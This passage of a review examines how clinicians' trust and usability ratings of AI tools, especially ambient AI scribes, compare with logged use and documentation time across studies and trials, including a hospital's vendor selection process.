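Trust questions are easy to ask, and they can help explain decisions that system logs only record. Suppose nurses on two wards ignore half of the correct sepsis alerts. Nurses on the first ward do not believe the alerts because too many have been false. Nurses on the second believe them but are too busy with other patients to respond. The logs would look the same, but the hospital would need a more accurate alert on the first ward and more staff on the second.

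The answers can also show where clinicians want more evidence. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute care clinicians, in which 75 per cent trusted AI for stable patients on a ward but only 44 per cent trusted it for critically ill patients in intensive care. A general question about trust in AI would not have shown this difference. A hospital could use such a result to decide where to test a tool first, or which patients to include in its validation study.

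Low trust has several possible causes, so it helps to ask clinicians about the causes as well as their level of trust. Choudhury and colleagues point out that clinicians may report low trust in an AI because they doubt their own ability to use it safely. Training might help these clinicians, whereas better explanations of the AI's output might not.

Trust ratings are most informative when researchers collect them for individual recommendations, before revealing which ones were right, and compare them with what each clinician did. Kopka and colleagues' short scale has only four items and correlates at 0.96 with the full version, so answering it repeatedly need not take long, but researchers would first need to test it with clinicians. Asking clinicians why they rejected advice can add information that ratings don't provide. In the study of traditional Chinese medicine, practitioners rejected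 only seven recommendations outright, mainly because they disagreed with the AI's philosophy of treatment, a disagreement that redesigning the screens would not have resolved.

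## Field studies and trials that compare ratings with use

Experiments on reliance record how clinicians respond to a piece of advice within minutes, but researchers can observe adoption only over weeks or months of ordinary work. They have compared questionnaire answers with later use, first for office software and more recently for AI scribes, whose use is recorded in detail in the EHR's logs.

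### TAM answers and later use

Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, reviewed 79 studies that tested TAM's variables against use. They counted a test as successful if it found a statistically significant link, and averaged the share of successful tests across studies.

| Variable tested against use | Average share of successful tests |
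|---|---|
| Behavioural intention | 0.90 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.75 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.59 |
| Perceived usefulness, self-reported use only | 0.78 |
| Perceived usefulness, logged use only | 0.53 |

Intention to use a technology had the most consistent link with actual use. Perceived ease of use, which overlaps heavily with the SUS, had the least consistent link. Perceived usefulness was linked to use in more than three-quarters of tests when people reported their own use, but in only about half when computers recorded it. Common method variance could produce this gap, since correlations can be inflated when the same people report both their opinions and their use.

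However, the 0.53 figure comes from only nine studies. If each had run a single test, the 95 per cent interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so chance could explain the whole gap.

Turner and colleagues used vote counting, which measures how often researchers detected a link but not how strong it was, because significance also depends on the number of participants. The rough estimate from Davis's studies was a correlation of 0.30 between early usefulness ratings and later use. A study of 40 people would detect a correlation of that size slightly less than half the time, and a study of 150 people about 96 per cent of the time. A success rate of 0.53 could therefore come from small studies of a real but modest link. In a study of 400 people, even a correlation of 0.20 would nearly always be significant, although it corresponds to only 4 per cent of the variation in use. The success rate of 0.90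 for intention is therefore also compatible with weak prediction. Journals may also be less likely to publish unsuccessful tests, which would raise all five figures.

In *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996), Szajna asked participants to rate an e-mail system's usefulness and ease of use and to state their intentions to use it, then measured their actual use 15 weeks later. The model was valuable for predicting intentions, but the results suggested that self-reported use may be a poor substitute for actual use. This casts some doubt on the many TAM studies that rely on self-reported use.

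Turner and colleagues also describe a company where a TAM questionnaire gave a favourable result for a new technology that nobody was using a year later. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates Fishbein and Ajzen's warning that intentions predict behaviour less well as time passes. A hospital that surveys its doctors the week after introducing an AI scribe could likewise mistake favourable ratings for a sign of lasting use.

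### Usability scores and logs in two scribe pilots

*Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-month pilot that gave 48 physicians at Stanford the AI scribe DAX Copilot. Usability scores rose by an average of 10.9 points among the 38 physicians who completed surveys both before and after the pilot. The abstract doesn't name the usability questionnaire, so these may not be SUS points or comparable with SUS norms.

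The physicians also rated the scribe against their current documentation resources, and found the scribe more usable (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2025). The 10.9 points are therefore the difference between a new tool and the old way of working, not an improvement in either. The scribe probably had a low score to beat, since US physicians had rated their EHRs at 45.9 on the SUS.

The pilot had no control group, and ten of the 48 physicians did not complete both surveys. If those ten had seen no difference between the scribe and their old tools, the average gain would have been 8.6 points. According to *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, Shah and colleagues themselves called for more diverse participants and objective measures.

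In a companion paper with the same main title, Ma, Liang and colleagues analysed the EHR logs of 45 Stanford physicians over three months. The physicians used the scribe in 9,629 of 17,428 visits (55 per cent), though the share varied widely among physicians. The median time per note fell by 34 seconds. Daily documentation time fell by about 7 minutes, and total daily time in the EHR fell by about 20 minutes. A scribe mainly affects documentation, so the much larger fall in total EHR time suggests that something else may also have changed during the pilot. Both papers report only group results, which can't show whether the physicians who rated the scribe most usable also used it most.

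Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) used the SUS in a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*. In the pilot, 46 clinicians from 17 specialties used DAX Copilot for five weeks after two weeks of set-up and training. All 46 completed the first survey and 37 completed the second.

| Measure | Before | With the scribe |
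|---|---|---|
| SUS score | Not measured | 76.6 |
| Net Promoter Score (−100 to 100) | Not measured | 0 |
| Agree that the scribe could improve their workflow (1 to 7) | 6.02 | 6.08 |
| Confident that AI can record and interpret a conversation (1 to 7) | 4.78 | 4.86 |
| Distracted by documentation while talking with patients (1 to 7) | 5.67 | 2.27 |
| Logged minutes in notes per appointment | 10.3 | 8.2 |
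| Logged after-hours minutes per workday | 50.6 | 35.4 |

The scribe's SUS score of 76.6 is a B on the curved scale, yet 13 clinicians would strongly recommend it and the same number gave it 6 or less out of 10. Clinicians' comments help to explain this: several complained about inaccurate or wordy drafts, and one said that checking and correcting the text took at least as long as writing notes without the scribe.

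The clinicians' confidence in the AI hardly changed, although they felt far less distracted and spent less time on notes. The confidence question is closer to a trust item than anything in the SUS is. If clinicians came to trust the AI more as they found it more convenient, their confidence ratings should have risen.

After adjustment for differences in specialty, workload and patients, the logged savings fall to 1.6 minutes per appointment and 8.6 minutes of after-hours work per day. The main analysis also excluded weeks in which a clinician didn't use the scribe, so it estimates the savings only for weeks when clinicians used it. A hospital that pays for everyone's access would probably save less time per clinician.

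### Perceived and logged time savings

The first item on TAM's usefulness scale is about finishing tasks more quickly. For an AI scribe, researchers can compare physicians' answers to a similar question with the time recorded in the EHR. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 252 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. About 90 days after they started using a scribe made by Ambience Healthcare, the physicians reported whether it had increased or decreased their documentation time. The researchers compared each answer with that physician's logged time in the 12 weeks before and 12 weeks after adoption, leaving out a settling-in period.

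A large majority, 86.5 per cent, believed that the scribe saved them time, and the logs agreed on average. In the full group of 310 users, documentation fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. But the physicians who reported the biggest savings were not reliably the ones whose logged time had fallen most. The statistical model predicted how likely a physician was to choose the most favourable answer, that the scribe "significantly" decreased documentation time:

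| Change in logged time | Predicted chance of the most favourable answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31% | 24% to 38% |
| 20 minutes less per scheduled hour | 43% | 29% to 56% |

Saving 20 minutes per hour would eliminate nearly all of an average physician's documentation time. Even so, fewer than half of the physicians who saved that much would be expected to give the most favourable answer, compared with nearly a third of those who saved no time. The overall association was not statistically significant, but the intervals were wide enough to include a moderate one.

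The physicians' answers were not necessarily wrong, because the question was about the scribe's effect, whereas the logs also reflect everything else that changed, such as sicker patients. A physician whose documentation time stayed level during a difficult winter could be right that it would have risen without the scribe. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that relief from having to remember the conversation may feel like saved time. The answers were also so uniformly positive that there was little variation to relate to the logs. The researchers excluded the ten physicians who said that the scribe increased their documentation time, because they were too few for the model.

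*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on 79 clinicians in one Hawaii medical group who used the scribe Abridge for three months. The gap between surveys and logs looks even larger in this study, though much of it comes from comparing different things.

| | Survey | EHR logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who | All 79 clinicians | The 45 who used the scribe for at least 60% of notes |
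| What | Time in the EHR outside clinic hours | Time writing notes at any hour; EHR time in evenings and at weekends |
| Result | The number reporting 8 or more hours a week fell from 25 to 6 | Notes: 13.6 minutes less per day; evenings and weekends: 3.6 minutes less per day (not significant) |

The survey used ranges of hours, so its average has to be estimated. If answers of three hours or less averaged 1.5, answers of four to seven averaged 5.5 and longer ones averaged 9, the reported time outside clinic hours fell from about 4.8 to 2.6 hours a week, a saving of just over two hours. The logged after-hours saving comes to only 18 minutes a week for someone who sees patients five days a week. Even the total saving in note writing comes to only 68 minutes a week, and that figure is for the most frequent users.

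Some of the difference comes from how after-hours work is defined. The EHR counts weekday work as after-hours only before 7 a.m. or after 5.30 p.m. A doctor who finishes clinic at 4 p.m. and then writes notes for an hour would reasonably report an hour outside clinic time, but the log would show none. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also have misjudged their time, and that the scribe may reduce mental effort more than it saves time. Clinicians' average rating of how rushed they felt fell from 14.6 to 6.1 on a scale of 0 to 20, a much larger change than the 21 per cent reduction in note-writing time.

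### Randomised trials and comparison groups

In a study without a control group, a change in ratings or logged time could come from the season, new staff or an EHR update. Lukac and colleagues addressed this with a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). For two months, they assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The table shows differences from the control group, with 95 per cent intervals, except for use and inaccuracies.

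| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Logged time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout, stress and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
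| How often physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Survey results were better with both scribes than with usual care and differed little between the two. DAX Copilot did slightly better, if anything, and physicians used it slightly more, but only Nabla reduced the logged time in notes. A hospital choosing on survey results alone would have had no reason to prefer Nabla. The difference between the scribes is uncertain, however. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the trial's preprint, compares them directly and reports a difference of 7.8 per cent, with an interval from 0.1 to 15.5.

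Favourable ratings also coincided with limited use, as physicians who had a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, it cut the time spent on those notes by roughly a third. Wider use might have saved more time in total but less per visit with the scribe, since physicians probably chose the visits that suited it best.

In a second randomised trial, which introduced scribes to clinicians in stages, the scribes saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day and reduced work exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Pooled results are less certain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, estimates that scribes reduce documentation time by 0.24 standard deviations,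 with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

The largest comparison is observational. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), followed 1,809 clinicians who received access to an AI scribe and 6,772 who did not, at five US academic institutions. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change among clinicians without the tool from the change among those with it:

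effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters' average documentation time went from 2.68 to 2.57 hours, while that of the other clinicians rose from 2.55 to 2.66. The simple calculation gives:

(2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.22 hours, or about −13 minutes

After adjustment for the number of visits, the month and lasting differences between clinicians, adopters spent an estimated 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. After-hours work did not change significantly. A study of the adopters alone would have estimated a documentation saving of 7 minutes, because it would have missed the rise in documentation time among non-adopters. It would also have estimated a saving of 35 minutes in total EHR time, mostly because it could not account for other changes. A study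 without a control group can therefore understate or overstate a scribe's benefit.

Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure ratings or burnout, but the modest time savings they found are relevant to interpreting favourable ratings. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, senior author Rebecca Mishuris says such modest savings are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout found in earlier studies. Clinicians may like scribes because writing notes takes less effort or because they can look at the patient. TAM's item on whether a system makes the job easier might capture these real benefits, but favourable ratings given for these reasons are poor evidence of time saved.

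### What the studies count as adoption

Studies of scribes use the word "adoption" for quite different things, and the choice affects how successful a tool appears.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Clinicians in the sample who received access, whether or not they used it | 21% |
| Harvey and colleagues | Participants who used the scribe for at least 60% of notes | 57% |
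| Adler-Milstein and colleagues | Average share of a user's weekly visits with the scribe | 59% |
| Ma and colleagues | Share of all users' visits with the scribe | 55% |
| Lukac and colleagues | Share of all users' visits with the scribe | 30% to 34% |

Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32 per cent of the clinicians with access used the scribe in at least half of their visits. That figure counts the 452 clinicians whose level of use was unknown as infrequent users. Among those with known use, the share was 43 per cent. Frequent users spent 27.3 fewer minutes on documentation, and the rest spent 9.8 fewer.

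Total use can be high even when each clinician uses a tool lightly. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 7,260 physicians at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente used AI scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months. If all of them had access throughout, that is about 25 visits per physician per month, or little more than one per working day. A questionnaire that asks only whether clinicians use a scribe would not distinguish a physician at that level from one who uses it in every visit.

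### Volunteers, dropouts and required use

Nearly all of these studies relied on volunteers. Clinicians opted in at four of Rotenstein and colleagues' five institutions, and the trial in Los Angeles recruited through e-mails and referrals by department leaders. Randomisation makes the groups in that trial comparable with each other, but not with physicians who never volunteered. At Penn, participants rated the scribe's potential to improve their workflow at 6.02 out of 7 before they had used it. When ratings are uniformly high, a relationship between ratings and use can also be harder to detect.

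The 310 physicians in the UCSF study were 19 per cent of those eligible. By 2026, 70 per cent of UCSF physicians were using AI scribes, according to Medical Economics. Most current users therefore started later than the physicians whose opinions Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed, and may be less enthusiastic or have less documentation work for a scribe to save. Still, the spread of the scribes is some evidence that favourable early ratings were a reasonable guide to whether colleagues would adopt them.

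People who stop using a tool are less likely to answer questions about it. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians in six US health systems before and after 30 days with Abridge. Only 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys. If those 272 would have given the scribe a SUS score of 80 and the other 179 a score of 60, the published average would be 80, but the average for everyone would be 72. Hospitals have usage logs even for people who ignore surveys, so they can check whether those people use the tool less.

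Clinicians also know whether they have a scribe, so researchers can't blind them. In a randomised trial, physicians who are disappointed not to get a scribe may report more stress, which would make the scribe look better. Who sends the survey and how it is worded can also bias the answers. In Olson and colleagues' study, the scribe's maker distributed the questionnaires at five of the six health systems, the answers weren't anonymous, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". Participants reported 54 fewer minutes of after-hours documentation a week. Researchers independent of the company did the statistical analysis, but that can't remove bias already present in the answers.

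Use can also improve ratings. A doctor who records visits for three months learns which ones suit the scribe and how to phrase findings aloud, and may then find it easier to use. In a survey at the end, frequent users would give higher ratings because they had used the scribe more. Measuring ratings first and use later, as Szajna did, helps to separate this effect from the effect of users' opinions on their use. Researchers also need to account for how much each person used the tool at the start, because keen users in the first week tend to give high ratings and to remain keen users.

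Ratings are also hard to compare with use when a tool is compulsory. If every nurse in a hospital receives a sepsis alert on the same screen, the logs show the same exposure whether nurses value the alert or resent it, so ratings cannot correlate with use. This would not mean that the questionnaire had failed to measure opinion. What nurses do after each alert would be more informative, such as whether they examine the patient or close the message at once. Clinicians in the scribe studies could generally choose when to record, so their results may not apply to compulsory tools.

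### Using ratings to choose a product

Hospitals often have to choose a product before they have any usage logs of their own, and ratings can influence that choice. Frost, Collier and colleagues describe in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026) how McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, chose an AI scribe. McLeod's team began with product listings from KLAS and another marketplace, and shortlisted four vendors.

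In the first test, which focused on the scribes' notes, three physicians held 15 scripted consultations with staff who played patients. The consultations included strong accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. The scribes recorded them, and 25 evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which product had written them. Vendor 1 received 57 points, vendor 2 received 44 and vendor 3 received 25. Physicians on the panel ranked them in the same order. McLeod excluded the fourth vendor because of its price and contract terms.

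The second test focused on how the product fitted into the EHR. Vendors 1 and 2 each demonstrated their scribe, with their own staff acting as the clinician. Nearly 20 physicians watched both demonstrations and voted, and about 90 per cent preferred vendor 2. Technical reviewers agreed, citing features such as voice commands and summaries of patients' charts. McLeod had planned a side-by-side trial of the two products but cancelled it because opinions were so consistent.

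The vote reversed the ranking from the blinded test. That may have been the right decision, since a slightly better note is little help if it is hard to get into the EHR. But the physicians had watched the scribes without using them, and they knew which vendor made each one. Their votes measured expected usefulness and ease of use after a demonstration, much as Davis had proposed for prototypes. Their agreement was not strong evidence either, because they had all seen the same two presentations. Frost and colleagues say that the process reduced vendors' influence, which fits the blinded test better than the vote.

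McLeod then tried vendor 2's scribe for 90 days. The number of clinicians behind each result shrank considerably:

| Group | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Started using the scribe | 49 |
| Still generating notes at 30 days and at 5 to 8 weeks | 39 |
| Met the conditions for the analysis, including use in more than 20% of visits | 23 |
| Answered the survey | 18 |

Among the 23, the median time in notes fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment. All 18 survey respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the scribe 10 out of 10, although their median rating of its accuracy was 7.5. These respondents were only about a third of the 49 clinicians who started using the scribe. The other 31 did not answer the survey, and ten of the 49 had not kept using it.

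McLeod set no fixed targets for the pilot and judged its success by weighing costs against clinicians' usability ratings and their perceived reduction in documentation work. At UCSF, perceived time savings were only weakly related to logged savings, so a hospital that weighs perceived savings against costs could overestimate its financial return. McLeod's choice of participants may instead have led it to underestimate the return, because it limited the pilot to physicians who were already among the most efficient at documentation, and UCSF's less efficient physicians saved the most time. There was no control group, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the season could have affected the results. The lead author has since been invited to join the vendor's advisory board.

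Clinicians do seem to have kept using the scribe. After McLeod offered it more widely in January 2025, 250 clinicians started using it and 81 per cent met the hospital's definition of adoption, about the same as in the pilot. This is better evidence of acceptance than either the vote or the survey, although the definition requires continued use without specifying how many visits each clinician must record. It also doesn't show whether vendor 1 would have done as well. The cancelled trial could have compared the two products on logged use, time in notes and the number of errors that clinicians had to correct. The trial in Los Angeles made a similar comparison in two months and found a difference in logged time between products that clinicians had rated almost equally.
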